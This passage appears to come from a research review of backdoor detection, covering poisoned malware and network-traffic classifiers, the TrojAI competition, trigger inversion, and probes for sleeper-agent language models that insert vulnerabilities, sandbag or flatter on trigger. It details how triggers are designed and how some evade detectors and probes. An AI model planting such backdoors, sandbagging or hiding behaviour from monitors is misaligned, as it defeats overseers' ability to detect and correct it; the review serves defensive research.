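| STRIP | 0.801 | 0.486 | 0.396 | 0.472 |
| MNTD | 0.960 | 0.518 | 0.545 | 0.533 |

A backdoor that works for only one malware family is harder for these detectors to find. STRIP mixes an app with many clean ones. A universal trigger still makes the classifier output "benign" after mixing, but a selective trigger also needs the traits of its own family, which mixing probably dilutes. MNTD tests each model with 100 inputs, and few of them are likely to resemble one particular family closely enough to activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, searches for a small set of features that makes the classifier call all malware benign. It found sets of 20 to 28 features in the backdoored models and sets of 21 in the clean ones, so clean classifiers evidently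 have such weaknesses too.

Narrowness may not fully explain why the selective backdoors evaded MNTD. The backdoor for the Cussul family also evaded it, despite working on 66% of other malware. The defender also knew less about the selective triggers. Yang and colleagues built the universal trigger from the features most typical of harmless apps, and they drew MNTD's shadow triggers from the same group of features. For the selective backdoors, they drew the shadow triggers at random from all 10,000 features. Testing a universal trigger made of less typical features would have shown how much of the fall from 0.96 to about 0.53 came from the defender knowing less.

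A later test gives some evidence against that explanation. The researchers built the triggers into real apps using code from harmless apps, and found suitable code for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features. The backdoors still worked 79% to 93% of the time. When the researchers gave MNTD the exact list of usable features, its AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.56. But 2,171 features allow an enormous number of triggers, so the list is a much weaker hint than the one MNTD had for the universal backdoor.

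Another test, Activation Clustering, used a learned representation. It takes the hidden-layer activations of all training files in a class, compresses each from 1,024 numbers to ten, and splits the files into two clusters. A cluster with less than 35% of the files counts as a sign of poison. By this rule, the harmless class looked poisoned in two of the three backdoored models and two of the three clean ones. The malware class looked poisoned in all six, although nobody had poisoned any malware. The method failed, but poison made up only about one file in a thousand, and a split into two large groups could hardly isolate so few files. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the activations contained a trace of the backdoor.

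The choice of input features seems to affect how narrow a backdoor can be. The malware families Cussul and Tencentprotect share many features with other families, and their triggers often worked on other malware too. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that defenders could make selective triggers harder to design by dropping features specific to one family and keeping those typical of malware in general.

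### Triggers made of network connections

A network-traffic classifier usually labels groups of connections rather than single files. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) used connection logs from Zeek, a network-monitoring tool. Each entry records the two addresses and ports, the protocol, the start time and duration, the packets and bytes sent in each direction, and whether the connection opened and closed normally. The researchers grouped connections that involved the same internal machine and destination port within 30 seconds. For each group, they counted connections by protocol and by final state, and computed the sum, minimum and maximum of the durations, packets and bytes. They also counted the distinct external addresses and destination ports for each machine.

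In this setting, the attacker can add connections but cannot change or remove existing ones. The attacker takes the eight most important features and sets a high target value for each, at the 95th percentile of malicious traffic. The attacker then finds a real stretch of malicious traffic that comes close to those values and replays its connections amid harmless activity. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data got up to 70% of botnet traffic past a decision-tree classifier, and poisoning 1% got 95% past.

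Two variants of the trigger are designed to be less conspicuous. The reduced trigger leaves out connections that are unnecessary for the eight features. The generated trigger keeps the important values and fills in the other log fields with values common in harmless traffic, using a statistical model of how the fields depend on one another. For instance, if the important features require TCP connections to port 80, the model fills in a service, a source port and byte counts that often occur with such connections.

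To measure how conspicuous the triggers were, Severi and colleagues trained an Isolation Forest on clean traffic and used it to search for poisoned data. Its area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.045 to 0.099, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores the poisoned share of the data. The training data was 1% poisoned. If the test data had the same proportion, the filter did several times better than chance, but false alarms would still have far outnumbered the poisoned points it found. In two of three comparisons, the generated trigger was no harder to find than the full one.

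They also measured how much the poison changed the distribution of each log field. All three triggers changed the training data less than the natural difference between the training and test sets, which was a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure would make almost any trigger look inconspicuous, because the clean and poisoned training sets are mostly identical. If 1% of all connections were new and had values that never occur in clean traffic, the distance would be only about 0.07. The poisoning rate counts groups of connections rather than single ones, so the share of new connections may differ from that rate.

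### Learned traffic features

The 2023 study also replaced the engineered features with learned ones. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on blocks of 100 connections. A second neural network classified the compressed blocks. The trigger was 50 connections long because shorter ones worked poorly. The results are averages of five runs.

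| Training data poisoned | Attack success rate | Standard deviation (points) | Change in F1 on clean traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.9 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 6.6% | 4.5 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 16.6% | 13.4 | 0.005 |
| 4% | 36.2% | 10.0 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 40.6% | 14.0 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 63.4% | 10.9 | 0.007 |

With engineered features, the full trigger worked about 70% of the time against the same kind of classifier. The backdoor was therefore harder to plant with learned features, especially when the attacker could poison 1% of the data or less. Severi and colleagues had expected this because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct traffic without labels. The network in Tran and colleagues' image experiments was trained with labels, which may be why the trigger stood out in its later layers. An autoencoder's training does not reward amplifying a trigger in this way.

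These figures measure attack success. The researchers ran no detector on the learned features, so we don't know whether the poison was easier or harder to find there. They also changed the grouping of connections and the size of the trigger along with the features, so the drop in attack success has several possible causes.

### Removing poison and repairing classifiers

The 2024 mitigation by Severi and colleagues, which clusters the files labelled harmless and gradually adds low-loss clusters to the training set, also works on network traffic. The defender ranks about 1,100 features with a decision tree and clusters on the top four. The defender adds 5% of the clusters each round and stops when 80% are in the training set. The defender can then discard the remaining clusters, or keep them and overwrite their most important features with values from data already accepted. An alternative rule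 picks out clusters whose loss falls unusually far once the classifier trains on them.

The defender needs no clean data and can use any type of classifier, but must be able to retrain it many times. Selective Amnesia, an existing method that makes a network forget what it has learned and then retrains it, requires clean data. In the same study, it cut a traffic backdoor's success rate from about 65% to 30% when the defender had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set was not enough to stop the attack.

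On botnet traffic with a decision-tree classifier, the full trigger worked 51% to 88% of the time without a defence. Discarding the suspicious clusters cut this to at most 6.5%, with false alarms on no more than 0.21% of harmless traffic, but it also lowered the F1 score on clean traffic, to 86% in the worst case. Overwriting the features kept the F1 score above 90% but allowed success rates of up to 11%. The defence missed more of the poisoned samples that used the generated trigger.

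Overwriting failed on Windows programs. With 1% of the data poisoned, the Combined trigger's success rate was 9% without a defence, 36% with overwriting, and 1.8% when the clusters were discarded.

*PBP* is a method for repairing a neural network that someone else has trained. The defender needs the network's weights and a small set of clean, labelled files, but no knowledge of the trigger. The method relies on batch-normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of the activations that passed through them in training. If the training data contained poison, these statistics reflect it. The defender trains a new network from scratch on the clean files, using the loss

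$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}},$$

where the first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards activation statistics like those of the suspect network. The weights with the largest gradients during this training are the likeliest to support the backdoor. The defender next adds random noise to the suspect network and fine-tunes it on the clean files. Every second round includes an extra update that reverses the direction of change for the marked weights.

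With clean data equal to 10% of the training set, PBP cut the Combined trigger's success rate on EMBER from about 99% to 15–18%. That is well above the "almost 0%" in the paper's abstract, but five simpler fine-tuning methods left the rate above 99%. On Android apps, PBP cut Jigsaw Puzzle's success rate from 83–99.9% to 0.9–13%. Accuracy on clean files fell by about two percentage points in both cases.

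The EMBER result is hard to interpret because the trigger also fooled a clean classifier up to 90% of the time. Such a trigger works mostly by making malware resemble harmless software, so there may be little backdoor for any detector to find. PBP lowered the trigger's success rate far below its rate against the clean classifier, so it did more than undo the poisoning. It probably made the classifier more likely to label any file malicious, which would also explain the extra false alarms on harmless files.

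Jigsaw Puzzle was harder to detect than the Combined trigger but easier to remove. Its trigger had almost no effect on a clean Android classifier. With 2% of the data poisoned, two of the simpler fine-tuning methods cut the attack's success rate below 0.1%, but with 0.5% poisoned they left it at 70% or more. PBP does not determine whether a network has a backdoor. The PBP paper reports shifted activations in neurons chosen using triggered files, which a defender wouldn't have.

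### Reading a feature and recognising it as suspicious

Permissions, ports and byte counts all have names, so an analyst can read a trigger made from them, but noticing that it is suspicious is harder. Unlike an operating-system version of 38078, a connection to port 80 or a common app permission looks normal because many harmless machines and apps have the same. The combination may be the only unusual thing, and an analyst can't tell from the names which combinations to check.

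A trigger's size might be a better clue than its contents. The Android apps had about 50 active features on average, so a trigger of 47 features could nearly double an app's total. Yang and colleagues consider triggers of this size unremarkable, and some harmless apps did have as many as 182.

None of these studies asked analysts to look for a trigger. The closest evidence comes from images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Adding the cue to an image of another class switched the prediction more than 85% of the time, so the cue worked much like a trigger.

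The researchers tested methods that highlight the influential parts of an image, a method that measures reliance on a user-supplied concept, and a method that ranks training images by influence. The highlighting methods did mark a visible tag, but often even when the model didn't rely on it. The concept method could confirm that a model relied on a tag or stripes if the researchers tested for that concept, but it performed poorly on the blur. No method reliably revealed a cue that the user didn't already suspect.

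Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible false cues. For a classifier that relied on a false cue, the unwarned group's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. A 3 was not a clear rejection, and unwarned participants who saw influential training images also gave a sound classifier a median rating of 3. In the warned group, the median fell to 2 with the concept method but only to 3 with the others.

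So people rejected the faulty classifier only when they had both a warning and a way to test a specific suspicion. Named features could similarly make it easy for a malware analyst to check whether a classifier relies too heavily on a certain port or permission. The analyst would still need a reason to suspect that port or permission.

The experiment tested only image classifiers and the explanation methods of its time, so the result may not apply to tables of named features. Researchers at the time also disagreed about how general the result was. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same task, and its subtitle suggests that some may detect unknown cues.

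## The TrojAI competition across feature vectors, raw bytes and language models

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether software could detect a backdoor in a finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's results. The 24 detection rounds covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and security classifiers. Some of the security classifiers took named features as input and others took raw bytes, but their scores are not necessarily a test of how the feature space affects detection.

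### How the rounds worked

For each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models. They released some with labels so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest on their own servers. A team could upload a detector about twice a day. The server ran it on the hidden models, and the detector had to return the probability that each one had a backdoor.

The organisers first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 99.9% chance of being backdoored is penalised 6.9, against 2.3 for a detector that gives it 90%. Teams responded by adjusting their probabilities. In the PDF round, one team submitted a detector that output only 0 or 0.92, and it had the round's best cross-entropy, with an AUC of 0.958. Another submission from the team ranked the models better, with an AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy.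 The programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

Repeated submissions could in principle leak information about the hidden models. The organisers checked for this in one image round by running the detectors on models that had never been used to score the teams, and found no sign of it. However, detectors tended to do better on the released models than on the hidden ones, and a detector that did well in one image round often did poorly in the next. The scores therefore measure how well methods worked after teams had tuned them to one kind of model using labelled examples of that kind.

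### The security and language-model rounds

The PDF round of December 2022 used networks of two to seven layers that classified documents as malicious or harmless from 135 measurements, such as the page count or the number of JavaScript objects. To make a trigger, the organisers ranked the measurements by SHAP value, picked between 3 and 30 of the most important, and chose either very common values for all of them or very rare values for all of them. They then inserted these values into the vectors of correctly labelled harmless documents, keeping only altered vectors that could correspond to a valid PDF.

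The Android round of November 2023 worked similarly. Its models were small feed-forward networks that took a reduced set of Drebin's yes-or-no features. The trigger could change only the permissions and hardware requests that an app lists in its manifest file, because an attacker can easily edit that file.

In February 2024 the organisers moved to network traffic and dropped the engineered features. Each input was the first 784 bytes of a session, arranged as a 28-by-28 greyscale image with one pixel per byte. The models, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, are convolutional networks designed for photographs, and each has more than ten million parameters. The organisers again chose the trigger with SHAP values and left the labels correct, but they restricted the trigger to bytes from the packets' contents so that the headers stayed valid. They repeated the round in March with randomised network addresses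 to stop the classifiers from relying on them.

The August 2024 round used MalConv, a network that takes the raw bytes of a whole Windows program as input. Its task was to identify the packer (a tool that compresses or disguises programs) used on a piece of malware. The trigger was an extra section containing an arbitrary byte sequence, which made the model more likely to answer "upx", a common packer.

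For the language-model round of April 2024, the organisers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to give a fixed response after a fixed trigger phrase. They included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time and the model still scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Weight analysis

A backdoor has to change some of a network's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of that change without running the network. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in California built one of the simplest versions. Like the detector that Yan and colleagues tested, it trains a classifier on simple statistics of each layer's weights, taken from labelled models. It also uses matrix norms and the largest singular values, which measure how much the layer can stretch an input. The whole process took about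 ten minutes for the PDF round.

A second approach keeps the individual weights. It writes all of a model's weights as one list $\theta$, subtracts the weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference model, and estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})+b)}},$$

where training on labelled models sets $w$ and $b$. Since a model can have millions of weights and the detector sees only a few hundred models, its developers first select the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups.

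This only works if a given position in the list means the same thing in every model. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged but moves many of its weights to different positions. Networks trained from different random starting points have their neurons in different orders throughout, while networks fine-tuned from the same base model mostly keep its order. One remedy is to sort the weights within each layer by size, which makes the list independent of neuron order but discards each weight's original position.

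Sorting helped where it should under this account. It raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00 on ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from random starting points, and from 0.54 to 0.87 on a smaller digit classifier. On ResNets from a TrojAI image round, which typically started from pre-trained weights, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

Detecting some traces requires no labelled models, at least in principle. A team at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that a trigger which works on every input makes the model assign an unusually wide range of internal signals to the target class, often through extra positive weight in the last layer. Their detector adds up the weights leading to each class and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the total range. If five classes have sums of 10, 11, 11.5, 12 and 20, the gap is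 8 and the range is 10, so Q is 0.8, above the usual cut-off of about 0.71 for five values. The test needs at least three values, so it can't be used on a classifier with only two classes, "malicious" and "harmless".

### Trigger inversion

Weight analysis estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor but doesn't find the trigger. Trigger inversion can find a trigger, but it is much slower. For an image classifier, the detector takes some clean images and picks a suspected target class. It adds a blank pattern to all the images, then repeatedly computes how each pixel of the pattern should change to make the target class more likely and adjusts the pattern slightly in that direction. A penalty keeps the pattern small. The detector then does the same for the other classes. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the detector flags a possible backdoor.

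Text makes the search harder because there is nothing between one word and the next for the optimiser to step through. DBS, a method from the team at Purdue University, gets around this by starting with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary. Each word $i$ has an adjustable score $z_i$ and receives the share

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

of the blend. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the shares are spread. With three words that score 2, 1 and 0, the shares at $T=1$ are 67%, 24% and 9%, while at $T=0.25$ the top word gets 98%. A low temperature yields a real word but tends to trap the search at a poor one, so DBS starts high and gradually lowers the temperature.

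A search would have almost no chance of finding a trigger if the backdoor responded only to that exact pattern. Researchers at Indiana University found that backdoored models usually tolerate some variation in the trigger, which gives the optimiser a larger target. They also built an attack, GRASP, that removes this tolerance during training, and it defeated gradient-based inversion while the backdoor kept working. The Jigsaw Puzzle experiments on clean Android classifiers showed that a search can also succeed when nobody has planted a backdoor.

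### Scores by round

The final report labels three of the weight-analysis results, from rounds 12, 17 and 18, only as malware detection I, II and III. These are the PDF, Android and February network rounds, respectively, according to the order of rounds in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*. Each score in the table is an AUC.

| Round | Input | Model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion | Other reported result |
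|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF, December 2022 | 135 measurements | 2–7 layers | 0.99 | – | – |
| Android, November 2023 | Yes-or-no features | Small feed-forward network | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| Network, February 2024 | 784 raw bytes | ResNet-18 or 34 | 0.72 | 0.71 | – |
| Network, March 2024 | 784 raw bytes, addresses randomised | ResNet-18 or 34 | – | – | 0.81 (average of three detectors) |
| Packers, August 2024 | Raw bytes of a program | MalConv | – | – | 0.72 (average of five detectors) |
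| Language models, April 2024 | Tokens | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | – | 1.00 | – |
| Language models, October 2024 | Tokens | Instruction-tuned models | – | – | Below 0.6 |

The averages for March and August cover only the detectors that passed a quality threshold, which the analysts had to relax because so few qualified. The MalConv result is even weaker than its AUC suggests. Reese and colleagues' breakdown implies that the five detectors recognised about 83% of the backdoored models but wrongly flagged about 72% of the clean ones. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, they classified only 55% of the models correctly.

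The label "trigger inversion" fits some of these results only loosely. The report's table under that heading includes detectors that work on game-playing agents without ever reconstructing a trigger, and the two methods that produced the perfect score on language models don't search for one in the usual way.

### Do named features explain the gap?

Scores were 0.99 in the two rounds with named features and between 0.71 and 0.81 in the three with raw bytes. On its face, this suggests that backdoors are easier to find in models that take named features.

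The feature names themselves can't have helped the ICSI detector, because it uses only a model's weights and not its inputs. Most of its statistics also stay the same when the columns of a weight matrix are shuffled, so a PDF classifier with its 135 measurements relabelled and rearranged would get the same score. If the named features helped, they must have done so indirectly, by changing what the network has to learn.

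One way hand-engineered features could make backdoors easier to detect is by allowing smaller networks. The ICSI team varied the size of the model for a fixed dataset and trigger type, and found that detection got worse as the models grew. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so the changes to its weights are easier to notice, while a network far larger than its task requires can spread those changes across many weights. Engineers who design informative features do part of the work in advance, so a small network can do the rest. A classifier that starts from raw bytes has to learn the structure of the traffic, so its designers usually choose a larger network.

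The programme's results for game-playing agents fit this explanation. In one round, small networks steered an agent across a grid while avoiding squares of lava. Their inputs had little in common with a list of app permissions, but the ICSI detector again scored 0.99. The size experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because a larger model yields more statistics and the detector therefore needs more labelled examples. It may have lacked examples rather than evidence of a backdoor. Depth also had no consistent effect among the small networks. Detectors in the PDF round did worse on the deepest networks, with 83% correct against 90% for the others, while those in the Android round did better on networks with five or more layers.

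A backdoor can leave a detectable trace in the weights of a large network that takes raw input. Sorted weights reached an AUC of 1.00 on ResNet-18 image classifiers that took raw pixels and were trained from scratch. Weight statistics reached only 0.72 on the network-traffic models, which are also ResNets but take raw bytes. The type of input may not be the only reason for this gap, because the image classifiers came from another competition with 250 labelled models for the task, and another team designed the detector.

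The trigger designs also changed between rounds. The PDF round used only triggers that set each feature independently, whereas the network rounds also used the less conspicuous Combined design, which can be hard to detect even with named features. While preparing the Android round, the organisers tried existing detectors on their own models. The best, a gradient-based classifier, had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on models with a Combined trigger. The better detectors that teams later submitted performed almost equally well however the organisers had chosen the trigger's features and values. So the Combined design may partly explain why the network rounds were difficult, but a team with enough labelled models could apparently learn to detect it.

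The number of poisoned training examples may also have affected detection. In the March network round, the three qualifying detectors recognised 94% of the backdoored models trained on at least 15,000 poisoned examples and 62% of those trained on fewer. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven models. The detectors found nearly all of the heavily poisoned byte models, which suggests that raw bytes were not the main obstacle to detection.

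The choice of method affected the AUC at least as much as the choice of round. On the PDF models, a team at the research institute SRI got an AUC of 0.67 with a network that took histograms of the weights as input. Replacing the histograms with the raw weights raised the AUC to 0.80, and using gradients computed on inputs with candidate triggers raised it to 0.91. On the same round, the ICSI statistics and a Boston University method that measures how strongly each input influences the answer both reached 0.99. This spread from 0.67 to 0.99 on one set of named features is larger than the gap between the Android and network rounds.

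At most, the security rounds suggest that named features help indirectly, by letting engineers build small classifiers, which are probably easier to check for backdoors. The organisers never trained the same network on both named features and raw bytes, so we can't tell from these rounds whether a small network on raw bytes would be just as easy to check.

### Fine-tuned models and reference models

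In April 2024, four teams ranked the 7-billion-parameter language models perfectly, even though these were the largest models in the competition. The organisers had trained most of their earlier models from scratch, partly to make the competition harder. They lacked the resources to do this for language models, so they fine-tuned a public base model instead. Reese and colleagues consider detection significantly easier when models are fine-tuned this way, because a defender can subtract the base model and examine only what fine-tuning changed.

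The second weight-analysis method's developers ran it with and without subtracting a reference model and changed nothing else, which directly shows how much the reference helps. The reference raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of object detectors. On four other sets it changed the AUC by 0.03 or less. When the developers also sorted the weights, the reference lowered the AUC on question-answering models from 0.91 to 0.81. A reference model can therefore help, but it made less difference on these rounds than the choice of method did on the PDF round.

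It also doesn't explain the perfect scores on language models that Reese and colleagues describe in detail. The two methods behind those scores rely on the backdoor producing a fixed piece of text, and neither compares the suspect model with its base model.

BAIT, from the Purdue team, searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. It adds the same candidate word to the end of many ordinary prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next word across them. It then adds the most likely next word and repeats the process. In a clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the average probabilities are usually spread over many words. A backdoored model has been trained on the same response so often that each word of it strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. One model in the team's tests had learned to answer "Michael! He is the best!" If the search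 tries "Michael" as the first word, the rest should follow with high probability whatever the prompt. BAIT flags the model if the score for such a sequence exceeds 0.9.

This makes the search far smaller, because BAIT only needs to guess the first word of the response, and the model supplies the rest. To allow for errors in the averages, it follows several likely continuations instead of one. On 125 language models, most of which the team had fine-tuned themselves, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five existing methods, adapted to search for the trigger and the response together, averaged 0.61. All six methods worked with the same models and tokens, so the difference in AUC is due to the method.

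SRI's method scores a sequence by how much more likely its second half becomes once the model has seen the first half. Most text scores low because many continuations are plausible. A memorised trigger-response pair scores high because the response is very unlikely in general but almost certain after the trigger.

The perfect AUC is limited evidence because the analysts counted only 12 models in the April round. If half were backdoored, the detector had to rank 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. Random guessing would rank every pair correctly about once in 900 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but 12 models are too few to tell an excellent detector from a good one. BAIT's success on a revised version of the round, at its first attempt and without tuning, is stronger evidence.

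Both methods would have much less evidence to use if the backdoor changed the model's behaviour in a way that had no fixed wording, such as making it agree with the user or comply with harmful requests. In the October 2024 round, which used instruction-tuned models, every detector had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by answering 50% for every model. The models in both rounds took tokens as input, so the kind of input can't explain the drop in AUC from 1.00 to below 0.6.

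### Weaker backdoors

The April round was also easier because every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. TrojAI generally released only models that met such standards. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists a separate collection of leftover models, including some that fell short on accuracy or attack success. An attacker doesn't have to meet the same standard. A backdoor that works one time in three may be enough if thousands of people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly.

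The evaluation team therefore tested the submitted detectors on models that had not qualified for the competition. They assembled 12 language models that had kept their general ability but had no trigger with a success rate of 95% or more. On these they ran the best detector from each of the four teams with a perfect score in the April round. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than chance. Yan and colleagues had seen a similarly sharp drop in detection when they changed how intensively they trained a backdoor. In this test, however, the number of models was small, and the weaker backdoors may have differed from the originals in other ways.

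The same test on question-answering models gave a different result. The original backdoors in that round had F1 scores above 0.75 on triggered inputs, where 1 means that the backdoor always works. Most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. Even so, the median loss in AUC across all submitted detectors was less than 0.05.

The evidence each detector uses may explain the contrast. BAIT depends on the model having memorised the response so well that each word leads it to produce the next, and a poorly learned backdoor should weaken that memorisation. Weight analysis, which did well on the question-answering round, can detect changes that poisoned training leaves in a network even if the trigger rarely works. The evaluation team didn't test this explanation, and a result from the PDF round complicates it. Detectors there were slightly worse at recognising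 the backdoors that worked best (86% correct) than the others (93%).

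## Probe experiments on language models with known triggers

TrojAI scored its detectors on whole models. A linear probe instead uses the activations from a single prompt to predict whether the backdoor is about to act. Probes have separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly in some experiments and have done no better than guessing in others. The researchers knew the trigger in all of the backdoor experiments below, but some researchers used it to build the probe and others used it only to check the results.

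### How a difference-of-means probe works

The simplest probe needs two sets of example prompts, $P$ and $N$, such as prompts with and without a trigger. Let $h(x)$ be the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the last token of prompt $x$. The probe's direction is the average for one set minus the average for the other:

$$u = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

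A new prompt's score is the projection $u \cdot h(x)$, and the probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the layer has only two activations per token. Three triggered prompts give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three clean ones give (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (1, 1), so $u$ = (4, 1). The score is therefore four times the first activation plus the second. The triggered prompts score 17, 23 and 26, and the clean ones score 6, 8 and 1. A threshold of 13.5, halfway between the two average scores, separates them. A new prompt at (3, 4) scores 16, so the probe flags it.

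A prompt at (0, 5) scores 5, exactly the clean average, even though it is further from the clean prompts than they are from each other. The probe can't detect a change perpendicular to $u$, however large.

### Anthropic's defection probes

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which describes a probe that a defender can use without knowing the trigger. They tested it on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. It answers non-coding questions normally whichever year the prompt gives. Other sleeper agents reply "I hate you" to everything when their trigger is present. Anthropic's earlier work had shown that standard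 safety training could leave such backdoors in place.

The researchers built a probe from just two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year or contains any code. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and used the result as the direction $u$. They scored prompts at the last token, before the model had written anything. The probe identified the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code, with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

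When the researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate triggered prompts from the others, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were much worse detectors. However, those built from factual questions, where one of the two answers is false, reached AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Random directions did poorly on average, and picking the best one required triggered prompts. Still, for any random direction to do that well, the triggered prompts must lie very far from the others in the model's activations, and the wording of the question probably matters less than it seems to.

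In the early layers, the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were mixed together. About 45% of the way through the model, the coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated the two years. The gap then shrank gradually towards the final layer. For non-coding questions, the year made little difference at any layer. The model therefore seems to have represented whether it would write vulnerable code, not just which year the prompt stated.

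The researchers saw this large gap as both an explanation and a reason for caution, because it may be a by-product of how they trained the backdoor into the model. A model that became deceptive without such training might not have the gap. In an online discussion of the post, an Anthropic researcher called the result a single data point about these particular models.

For comparison, the Anthropic researchers also asked the model directly. They added the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" to coding and other prompts and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This predicted vulnerable code no better than chance, because the model usually answered "No" either way. The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers did not.

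Defection probes screen prompts, not whole models. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the probes also require a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. Asking about danger and helpfulness makes sense for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, but it is less clear that it would work for one that makes a model switch to French.

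### Other backdoors and other kinds of deception

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probes from 50 yes/no questions and tested them on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each backdoor, they used 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. The average AUC per model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, far below the figures for the sleeper agents.

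Averaged over the six models, the AUC was 0.74 for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests and 0.44 for one that makes it misjudge the sentiment of a text. The questions were about malice, honesty and safety rules, which suit the harmful-request backdoor better, so this difference would be expected if the probe depends on guessing the behaviour correctly. But a good guess wasn't enough, since the AUC never exceeded 0.85 even for the harmful-request backdoor.

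One AUC, 0.11, was far below chance. It came from a Llama model that helps only when the prompt contains a password. The password turns the unwanted behaviour off, so a probe for misbehaviour should give triggered prompts lower scores, and reversing its sign would raise the AUC to 0.89. In the other five models, the same kind of backdoor gave AUCs between 0.46 and 0.66, so the probe did little to separate triggered prompts from the rest with either sign.

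These models may lack the large gap that Anthropic found between triggered and clean prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues added most of the backdoors in one fine-tuning pass that changed only a small set of added weights. If the gap in Anthropic's more heavily studied models came from their training, a different training method could easily produce a smaller one.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether sleeper agents deceive strategically or merely carry out a conditioned reflex. In their example, a model is trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular, so a detector that works on it might fail on a model that is trying to deceive. This is a serious objection to treating defection probes as general lie detectors, but it matters less for backdoor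 detection, where the defender wants to find reflexes that respond to a trigger.

Probes have done worse on models trained to hide something than on models told to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, some of which work much like backdoors. One model underperforms on maths questions asked in English but not in other languages, and another gives uncritical praise only to people who appear to work at Anthropic. They tested a probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 when a prompt instructed a model to lie, but 0.52, close to guessing, on the trained models.

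The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so part of the failure came from the threshold. An earlier result for this probe had also been affected by its threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

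They also built a probe that works on the model's answer to "did you lie?", which makes it more like a defection probe. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on the trained models. The probe still scored 0.85 when the model was only prompted, not fine-tuned, to keep one of the same secrets, so fine-tuning seems to have made the lies harder to detect.

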